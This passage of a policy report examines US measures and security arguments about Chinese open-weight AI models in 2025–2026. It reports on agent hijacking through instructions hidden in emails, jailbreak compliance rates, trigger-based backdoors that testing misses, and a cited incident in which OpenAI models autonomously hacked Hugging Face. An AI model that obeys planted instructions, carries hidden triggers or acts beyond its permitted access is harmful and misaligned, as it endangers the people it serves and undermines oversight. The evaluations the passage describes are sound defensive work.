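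A rule of this kind targets conduct, so it would not apply to a Chinese developer that trained a strong open-weight model without using the outputs of American models, however dangerous the model was. Violations would also be hard to prove. Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told O'Brien that finding illicit distillation among legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Chan also doubted that Trump would want to upset Xi Jinping before a state visit to Beijing planned for mid-May.

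### The June 2026 orders on misuse

While Congress was debating distillation, a closed American model drew the administration's attention to misuse. Anthropic had revealed that its Claude Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in computer code, and experts expected Chinese developers to reach similar abilities soon. Trump had spent his first months in office removing Biden's rules on advanced AI, but on June 2 he signed an executive order that lets the National Security Agency decide when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Klare explains that developers could then volunteer such models for government review before release, to allow time to find and repair any flaws.

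Ten days later, the Commerce Department went much further. Its letter of June 12 imposed the licence requirement that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, officials cited a possible "jailbreak", a way to trick the models into ignoring their cyber safeguards. They note that the United States had applied export controls to chips but never before to an AI model. Biden's Diffusion Rule would have done so, but it never fully took effect.

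The stated reason and the legal basis did not match well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order nevertheless cut off access for foreign nationals of every country, and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the administration also extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

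Commerce eased the order on June 26 by letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure operators, Fortune (2026) reported. Fortune later reported that Commerce relaxed the remaining controls on June 30, after what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

The administration's harshest action against any model in these two years targeted an American company, and officials cited misuse as the reason. Although both models were closed, the episode matters to the dispute over open weights because officials who had used misuse only as an excuse for limiting open weights would not have needed to cite it here.

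### The debate after Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. In a post on X, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable and called the theft of American technology "unacceptable". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day.

Bessent, Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spent weeks privately debating what to do, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The newspaper cited more than half a dozen current and former officials from government and industry, five of whom said the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist of Chinese companies that make open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. Officials also discussed which models federal agencies could use.

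The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a separate Times report that the White House preferred bans on particular models to a general ban, on national security grounds. Such bans would be capability-based if officials picked models that had failed a test for dangerous cyber abilities, but origin-based if they picked only from a list of Chinese companies.

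After technology companies objected, the administration set the harsher options aside and focused on making American models more competitive. Industry officials did not expect tough measures before a visit by Xi in September. The timing suggests that diplomacy and commercial pressure both affected what the government was willing to do, regardless of its view of the security case.

Axios gives three explanations for the renewed interest in bans. Some opponents of regulation, such as the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left the administration, Chinese models had become stronger, and officials had new fears about cyberattacks. All of this happened within about a year, so it is not possible to tell from the record whether the policy shifted because officials changed their minds or because the staff changed. One person told Axios to expect slower methods than a ban, such as purchasing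 rules, threats to use the Entity List, and public pressure on companies that used Chinese models.

### The August framework

The June 2 order called for a framework setting out how the voluntary reviews would work. The White House finished it in August and did not plan to publish it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, companies can submit closed models for review under agreed security terms, and the framework states that nothing in it should restrict open models after developers release them.

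The August framework places more of the burden on closed developers, whose models are easier to control, and none on developers who have already published their model weights. Earlier proposals based on misuse, such as California's SB 1047, would have been harder on open developers.

Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist on AI policy, gave Axios a practical explanation. He said the framework depends on cooperation before release and "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", and that limits on the use of Chinese models were a separate fight that was still going on. Chan's explanation was that the administration feared a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Semafor had reported in July that a senior White House official left room for future executive action on China-related concerns about open models, while the national cyber director spoke of securing and strengthening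 America's open-source ecosystem.

### Autumn 2026

In early September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models. The bill would encourage people to adopt these models and would publicise the risks of Chinese alternatives, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Its supporters wanted to compete with Chinese open weights, which can be done without limiting anyone's right to publish.

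Other lawmakers again sought to restrict government purchasing. On October 1 Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern" and require them to avoid software that relies on those models. The Senate's draft of the next defence bill would extend the Pentagon's ban to more companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Tencent. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes both proposals and notes that neither had become law by mid-October. Commerce had also taken no new Entity List action over distillation by then. Zhipu, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, is on the list, but anyone can still download its weights.

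The Senate draft also covers "derivative models", meaning models built from a restricted one by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. The clause would cover a Chinese model under a new name, and it could also cover American products. Anysphere, a San Francisco company, has acknowledged that a version of its coding tool, Cursor, was based on a Moonshot model. Under the Senate's proposal, the Pentagon could probably not use that version.

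The executive branch restricted chips instead of weights. On November 16 Commerce issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, through data centres in other countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), Moolenaar welcomed the rule as a way to "protect America's lead in the AI race". The rule is the clearest case of a measure in force that supporters defended on grounds of relative power.

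Four days later, Moolenaar's committee and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report on Chinese models, drawing on a September advisory from three security agencies. Its main recommendations were to build an American alternative, find out where Chinese models are running, share information about threats and penalise illicit distillation.

### The capability-based bills

Some members of Congress meanwhile sought rules for dangerous models from any country. In July a bipartisan group introduced a "kill switch" bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". The sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models autonomously and inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

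The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), drew attention the same month. In *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, Restrepo (2026) thought it could become the first comprehensive federal framework for the most advanced AI. In August, a committee had yet to debate and amend it. After the Hugging Face incident, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules for containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

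*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals in Congress as of December 4, none of which had become law. They are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, these powers depend on how advanced or dangerous a model is, not on where it comes from.

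The consequences for open weights depend largely on when the powers apply:

- **MONITOR** would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. For an open-weight model, that is the only point at which a refusal can keep the weights private. A developer with a dangerous model might still win approval to sell access through an API, but not to publish the weights.
- **FRONTIER** sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator's power to block a dangerous model would protect the public from an open release only if officials used it before publication, so much would depend on whether testing came early enough.
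- **SAFE AI** would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Evaluators could find a danger before release. Liability could be harder on open developers, who might have to answer for copies outside their control, unless the final text excluded copies that other people had modified.

Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, August's voluntary review had become closer to a permission system within four months. In October, the White House also set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and it gave leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

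### The record by stated reason

The table groups measures by the reason their supporters stressed most. Where supporters said little, the grouping is based on the reason that the measure's contents most clearly imply. Within each group, measures that took effect come first, then bills and public statements, then proposals known mainly from anonymous sources.

| Main reason | Measure | Target | Status |
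|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | June 12 order, 2026 | Foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Took effect; relaxed by June 30 |
| Misuse | June 2 order and August framework, 2026 | Closed models before release | In effect; voluntary |
| Misuse | "Kill switch" bill, FRONTIER, MONITOR, SAFE AI | Dangerous models of any origin | Bills and a discussion draft |
| Compromise | Defence act, sections 1532 and 6604 | DeepSeek in Pentagon and intelligence systems | Law since December 2025 |
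| Compromise | No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, No Adversarial AI Act, China FIREWALL Act, Senate defence draft | Chinese AI in federal agencies | Bills |
| Compromise | Advisory and hosting order, 2025 | Chinese models in American companies | Anonymous reports; dropped |
| Dependence | Bill promoting American open models, 2026 | Choice of open models | Advanced in Congress |
| Dependence | Supply-chain rules, 2025 | Chinese open-weight models | Anonymous reports; dropped |
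| Copying | White House memo, April 2026 | Foreign companies that distil American models | Statement of policy |
| Copying | Huizenga bill, 2026 | Foreign companies that distil closed American models | Approved by a House committee |
| Copying | Sanctions, blacklist and cloud ban, July 2026 | Chinese makers of open models | Mostly anonymous reports; set aside |
| Relative power | Chip rule, November 2026 | Remote use of American chips by Chinese companies | Issued |
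| Relative power | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Support for American AI, including open models | Statement of policy |
| Relative power | Hawley bill, 2025 | All Chinese AI technology | Bill; no action after referral |
| Not reported | Entity List proposal, 2025 | Several Chinese AI laboratories | Anonymous reports; dropped |

Counting the rows would be misleading because the table lists prominent measures rather than a random sample, and a member of Congress can introduce a bill that has no chance of passing. Several placements are also debatable. Moolenaar defended the No Adversarial AI Act by citing theft and a new Cold War as well as hostile code, so it could go in three places. Dependence looks like a minor reason in the table partly because lawmakers often mentioned it alongside other reasons. A stated reason is also only evidence of a motive, since a senator who cares most about American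 companies' profits may find it easier to talk about spying.

Still, the stated reasons differ by target. Measures that cite misuse mostly cover closed American models or dangerous models of any origin. Those that cite compromise cover Chinese models, and usually only the government's use of them. This is roughly what one would expect if officials were sincere, since terrorists can use a model from any country, while a Chinese spy agency has more influence over Chinese developers. The July 2026 proposals fit this pattern less well. Kratsios complained about copying, but the options under discussion reportedly extended to Chinese makers of open models as a group, whether or not anyone had shown that each had copied an American model.

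The dates do not show China simply replacing misuse as the reason for restrictions. All the 2025 restrictions in the table targeted AI from China or other adversaries, but the table omits some capability-based proposals from that year. In September 2025, for example, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from deploying advanced models without federal evaluation. Misuse became more prominent in 2026, after Mythos gave officials a specific reason to fear cyberattacks, and by December it was the basis of the three most ambitious bills in Congress.

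## What are the separate security arguments about China, and what supports them?

Critics of Chinese open-weight models make four separate security arguments. A model may have flaws or hidden behaviour that harm the company running it. Its users may come to depend on a supplier that Beijing can control. Its developer may have copied American models to build it. And its success may help an authoritarian state gain stronger AI systems than its rivals. Together these form the inbound argument that Chinese open weights create danger or dependence when people in America or allied countries use them.

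The arguments need different evidence because a model could have no hidden flaws and still be a copy, or be developed without copying and still make customers dependent on its developer. The public evidence is strongest for ordinary security flaws and copying, and weakest for deliberate sabotage. None of the arguments applies only to open weights, and a closed Chinese model would be worse in some respects.

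### Compromise

A company that adopts a model lets it read documents, write code and, increasingly, take actions such as sending emails. The model could cause harm if outsiders can easily manipulate it, if it repeats Chinese government positions, or if its developer planted harmful behaviour in it. Government testers have published evidence for the first two risks, but not the third.

Most of that evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results.

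Some of the tests used the models as agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. An attacker can hide instructions in the emails and web pages that an agent has to read. For example, a customer's email requesting a refund from a travel company might also contain an order to send out the company's passwords, which a secure agent would ignore. Agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

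The ratio alone does not show how often an attack would succeed. If attackers fooled the American models once in 100 attempts, they would fool R1-0528 about 12 times, and if the American figure were 5, the R1-0528 figure would be about 60. The flaw could exist without any bad intent by DeepSeek, and a criminal in any country could exploit it. NIST describes hijacking as a growing risk for AI agents in general, and DeepSeek's models as more exposed to it than the leading American ones.

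CAISI also made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. According to CNAS (2026), one DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI asked it to help with hacking and online fraud, such as romance scams. CNAS counted five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026.

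These figures matter to a company if customers might manipulate its chatbot. They add less to the misuse case against open weights, because users can remove refusals from any model they download.

To measure political bias, CAISI checked how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. The DeepSeek models did so four times as often as the American ones, but the absolute rates were fairly low. On one set of questions, V3.1 agreed with such claims in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

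The language of the question mattered even more for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025 on a larger set of questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* shows that the model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic.

This bias stays in a model when someone downloads it. Graham Webster, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, notes in Tech Policy Press that Chinese models have some political discipline built into the weights at release. Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that worldwide adoption could therefore entrench narratives that Beijing favours. This is a real concern for a school or news service, especially one with Chinese-speaking readers, but a delivery company that uses a model to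 count stock has little reason to worry about it.

CAISI's results do not show that Chinese origin causes weak security, because the developers may simply have put less effort into defending their models against attack. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in June 2026. The model helped with developing cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. But NIST reported that it appeared potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. If Chinese models differ this much, a buyer learns more from testing a particular model than from knowing where it was made.

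CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which has a stake in the evaluation results. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Outsiders can repeat some of the tests, since the weights and several benchmarks are public, but CAISI built other benchmarks privately with universities and federal agencies.

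#### Possible backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that a developer hides in a model so that it appears only in response to a trigger. For example, a model might write secure code during testing but insert a weakness whenever a prompt names a particular defence contractor. The developer would need no connection to the customer's computers, because the behaviour would be in the weights.

Ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding a backdoor because the tester has to guess the trigger. A three-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, for example, would have 125 trillion possibilities. A model can therefore pass a security test and still have a backdoor. Failing a hijacking test is not evidence of a backdoor either, because carelessness explains the failure equally well.

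CAISI's main findings on DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 concern weak defences, permissive safeguards and political bias, not planted behaviour. The House Homeland Security Committee and another House committee reported on Chinese models in November 2026 and stated the concern more cautiously than some headlines did. They concluded that the models' behaviour and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The committees also received classified briefings and attached a classified annex, so officials may know more than they have published.

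In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, that accuses Chinese companies of copying American models. The advisory does not report that the agencies found compromised software.

Whether a possible backdoor justifies avoiding a model depends on how the model will be used. The same chance of a backdoor may be too high for a weapons laboratory but unimportant for a company that drafts advertisements. Anyone who cannot accept even a small chance will want to know who trained the model, because testing cannot rule out a backdoor. This is the best argument for a rule based on where a model comes from, though it relies on a judgment about the Chinese government's power over developers rather than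 on anything found in a model.

The argument also applies to closed Chinese models. They could have the same flaws, and their operators could also read customers' data or change the models without telling them. CNAS concedes in the full version of its article, on the law and policy site Just Security, that companies can inspect and retrain open weights and run them entirely on American hardware. It argues that this is not enough because the models are so complex.

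Openness worsens the problem in one respect, because a downloaded model is harder to trace. Someone can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product, so a hospital might use a Chinese model without knowing it.

### Dependence

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the fullest official version of the argument about dependence. Their chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese models to two earlier Chinese products that Americans bought because they were cheap and worked well.

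In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks, but carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. Police departments, farmers and power grid operators came to rely on drones from the Chinese company DJI before the federal government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025. The chairmen conclude that in both cases "the response came far too late".

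For the same thing to happen with AI, American companies would have to adopt Chinese models widely and find them hard to replace, and Beijing or the developers would have to be willing to exploit that dependence. There is better evidence for wide adoption than for the other conditions.

#### Adoption and the cost of leaving

The committees began their investigation in April 2026 and examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. According to the House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees also asked whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. They found that the United States lacked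 a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance companies wanted.

The examples of three well-known companies illustrate how adoption happens, but they don't establish how common it is. The committees concluded that American businesses already used Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use was hard to track. If so, nobody can say with confidence how dependent the economy has become on them.

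Download counts are only weak evidence of how widely DeepSeek's models are used. Downloads on sharing platforms rose nearly 1,000 percent between January 2025 and CAISI's report that September. But DeepSeek released R1 that January, so the count started low. A company can also download a model once and serve millions of customers with it.

Other figures show that American developers could compete. Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10 percent as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as R1 had in its first month, and less than 5 percent as many as OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss. So gpt-oss had at least about twice as many first-month downloads as R1. CAISI also found in 2025 that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. TechRepublic identified the American model as GPT-5-mini, which is closed, so the lower price does not help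 a company that wants weights it can run itself.

Counting only the most prominent model in a product can also understate adoption of Chinese models. According to coverage reposted by longform.social, a US government commission on China cites Nvidia research on AI agents in which small models handle most of the routine steps at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of leading models. A company might advertise an American model while using a Chinese one for much of the work.

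Replacing a Chinese model appears easier than replacing a telephone network. A company has to choose another model, repeat any fine-tuning and test whether its product still works. Garbarino and Moolenaar estimate that this can take months, whereas replacing telecommunications equipment took years and billions of dollars. Their comparison is stronger on the difficulty of tracing what needs to be replaced, because an engineer can find a Huawei radio on a tower but may not know which model a supplier used to build its software.

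#### Licences, subsidies and intentions

Some new licences from Chinese developers require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The committees take this as a sign that the developers have begun to charge for what they used to give away. But a new licence generally affects only the models released under it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, so a company that downloaded it could keep using that version even if Z.ai charged for the next one, though the quality would gradually fall behind what competitors use.

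The committees also point to state support. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committees say leading developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. They quote researchers at a state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which means making customers reluctant to leave.

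The State Council's directive is better evidence of policy than the researchers' phrase, but a government can want influence without planning to cut anyone off. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank that favours a hard line on China, told Smalley that Beijing was using its traditional mix of state policy and capital to kill competition. He said companies would, as always, ignore security to save money up front.

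#### Where the Huawei comparison fits best

The comparison fits developing countries better than it fits American companies. A Lawfare article says that after a Chinese company built Ethiopia's telecommunications network, the country needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain its bargaining position. The article argues that open weights now serve the same purpose as subsidised equipment did then. They cost almost nothing, but are useless without the technology around them. If Chinese companies also supply the data centres and cloud services, a country that could easily replace the model would still depend on those companies for the infrastructure to run one.

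Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that one speaker at a CNAS event in June 2026 warned of a "Huawei model on steroids", in which developing countries would rely on Chinese infrastructure that did not work with American technology. It also reports a different concern from Saif Khan, a former US official, who expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open weights because the United States had restricted access to its own closed models.

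Khan was referring to the June order against Anthropic. Days later Z.ai released GLM-5.2, promising "borderless access" to a model that any company could download. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, and a Japanese laboratory advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Lawfare treats all three as responses to the order. Customers abroad had seen the American government cut off access to leading AI models, so downloadable Chinese weights could look to them like protection against dependence.

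#### Beijing's draft export controls

In October 2026 the Chinese government gave American critics new evidence that it might restrict the supply of models. According to a July Reuters report cited by CNAS, its commerce ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with options up to a ban on public release. Later that month Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, but in the same speech called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. On October 1 Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, predicted that China's most powerful models would not remain freely downloadable.

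On October 16 the Chinese government published draft controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The draft treats several forms of access differently, as Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* explains:

- Technologies that open-source releases or academic papers have already made public would fall outside the controls.
- New exports involving open-source AI could qualify for easier treatment, including automatic licences.
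- Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and APIs without a licence.
- Officials could restrict the installation of a large model on a foreign customer's own machines if this transferred restricted technology.

China's draft export controls would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or core government work, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, and the public could comment until November 15.

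China's commerce ministry also wanted to prevent misuse of AI systems that could write and modify malicious software on their own and threaten critical infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) had noted in July that the Chinese discussions mirrored the American order against Anthropic, which also concerned hacking abilities. Both governments were considering this danger, and both wanted to keep valuable technology from a rival.

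*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a commentary by Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, described the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's longstanding support for open weights. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, argued instead that Beijing was showing it could stop the supply without actually doing so.

The draft strengthens the dependence argument's premise that Beijing might interrupt the supply of models. Critics had to suppose this before October, but they can now point to the administrative means Beijing would use. Even automatic licensing creates a step at which officials could later refuse a license.

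But the draft would not affect weights already released, so although Beijing could withhold new models, it could not disable existing ones. The draft would also leave APIs unrestricted. If Beijing restricted downloads but kept APIs open, foreign customers would have to move from models they control to services that a Chinese company could switch off at any time, which would make them more dependent on China.

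Free weights spread quickly, which helps Chinese developers win customers, but they also limit what the developers can do to those customers later. The dependence argument is therefore stronger for closed Chinese services, future versions and surrounding infrastructure than for weights a company has already downloaded.

### Copying by distillation

American officials and companies also argue that Chinese developers broke the rules to train their models on the outputs of American ones. They say the developers gained abilities this way that would otherwise have cost them much more, and then undercut the companies that paid for the original research.

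In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Just Security reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

Those numbers come to about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach in a few months. The accusation therefore depends less on the totals than on how Anthropic linked the accounts to the three laboratories and what the accounts were used to ask. According to Lawfare, American companies do not serve users in China, so students, professors, programmers and hobbyists there buy access through a grey market, as do AI developers. Disguised Chinese traffic is therefore not necessarily distillation.

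In the White House memo of April 2026, Kratsios added that distillation could remove guardrails meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reported that the State Department then told its diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments.

#### The September advisory

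The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI is the most detailed public accusation. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, through millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy, not a supplement to it.

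The agencies say the companies did this by sending requests through cloud providers, resellers or proxy services known as "transfer stations", which hide where the requests come from. The companies shared premium subscriptions among teams to save money, and if an American company blocked one route, their software automatically switched to another. They checked the quality of the answers, partly to detect whether the American company had tampered with them, and then trained their own models on the answers they kept.

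The most valuable answers include the model's reasoning, since a student model can learn the method as well as the result. American companies often hide this reasoning. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes a workaround in which the developer first gets an answer, then tells the model to invent reasoning that could have led to it.

The advisory accuses Moonshot of extracting a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. It also says DeepSeek's much-quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

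The agencies' list of distilled models only weakly supports the claim that copying explains DeepSeek's original success. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of the 12 came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so they cannot have contributed to the model that alarmed Washington. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but one of the listed models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late September 2025, after the stated period.

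The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a licence that allows almost any use. Training on its outputs is not comparable to using fake accounts to reach a closed model. This does not refute the broader accusation, which also rests on specific claims about routes and tactics. But the most important evidence is in access logs that outsiders cannot examine, held by American companies with a commercial interest in the outcome.

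The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that Beijing ordered them. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. After earlier accusations, the embassy had said that Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property.

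American critics reply, more substantively, that distillation is common in the industry and that authors, artists and news organisations are suing American AI companies for training on copyrighted work without permission, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out. These points weaken the moral complaint but don't affect whether Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique and object to unauthorised access on a large scale.

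How much the companies gained is uncertain. The agencies say distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but a developer still needs chips, engineers and its own training methods to turn the American models' answers into a strong model. Measuring the effect would require comparing a Chinese model with a version trained without those answers, which only the developer could build.

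The argument about copying applies whether or not a Chinese developer releases its model's weights. The American models at issue are mostly closed, and a Chinese developer that distilled Fable 5 and sold access to the result through an API would have broken the same rules as one that published the weights. Publishing them does more commercial damage, because every other company can then use the copied abilities for free.

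### Relative power

The broadest argument is about which country will have the best AI. Its supporters expect advanced AI to bring large military and economic advantages, and they fear what an authoritarian government would do with them. This is one of Amodei's two main concerns. The argument does not depend on Chinese models being insecure, addictive or copied, and its supporters would worry more about a good Chinese model than a bad one.

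CNAS argues that the Chinese military's adoption of these models threatens Americans, and that their spread among American companies is displacing American open-source developers. The House committees devoted an annex to Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force of the People's Liberation Army. Chinese military use is now easier to explain without pointing to American weights than in 2024, when researchers built the ChatBIT chatbot on Meta's Llama.

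The evidence on the size of the American lead is mixed and changes quickly. In September 2025 CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than DeepSeek's best in software engineering and cybersecurity. By June 2026 it judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, an American model released six months earlier. The House committees thought the gap had become even smaller in cybersecurity. But Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a test of cyberattack ability in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

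American officials have cited both the weakness and the strength of Chinese models as reasons for concern. Lutnick called DeepSeek's models far behind and therefore dangerous to rely on. A year later, Garbarino and Moolenaar warned that Chinese models were catching up. Both could be right, because a weak model can expose its users to attack and a strong one can help a rival state, but these are separate arguments that need different evidence.

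Publishing weights can help China in ways that a closed release would not. Beijing compensates for American export controls on advanced chips by releasing models that developers around the world then improve, according to an analysis by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. Open weights can also help Chinese chipmakers. Many developers use Nvidia's chips partly because they already use its CUDA software, and the analysis quotes a Chinese commentator who believes domestic products are rapidly eroding this advantage. If so, each popular Chinese model that runs well on Chinese chips gives customers another reason to buy those chips.

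In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) raises the related possibility that America's bet on the most advanced models is losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The United States could then lead on every benchmark while most of the world builds on Chinese technology. That would reduce American influence, but it would not give the Chinese military a better model than the American one.

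This argument does not easily support restricting open weights, because the Chinese government does not need a model to be public to use it. Suppose China's best published model is six months behind America's best. If its developer had kept the weights private, the Chinese military could still have used the model and the gap would still be six months, but Americans would have lost the chance to study it. If a Chinese laboratory built a model six months ahead of America's and kept it secret, the balance of power would change much more, and no rule about open weights would apply.

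Supporters of this argument therefore tend to focus on chips and distillation, which affect how good the next Chinese model will be. AsiaOne credits chip controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but says Chinese companies are finding ways around them. An article in Just Security questions the wider strategy, arguing that old assumptions about which technologies are chokepoints may no longer guide policy well.

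The two governments have cooperated on some risks despite their rivalry. They have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. These arrangements address dangers that neither country can avoid by staying ahead in AI, such as an accident or an attack by a third party.

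If Beijing keeps its strongest future models private, American companies will have fewer new Chinese weights to worry about. The fear of a stronger authoritarian rival would remain, and it might grow because American researchers could no longer download the best Chinese models and measure their progress.

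## Have open models reached the danger that the misuse case named?

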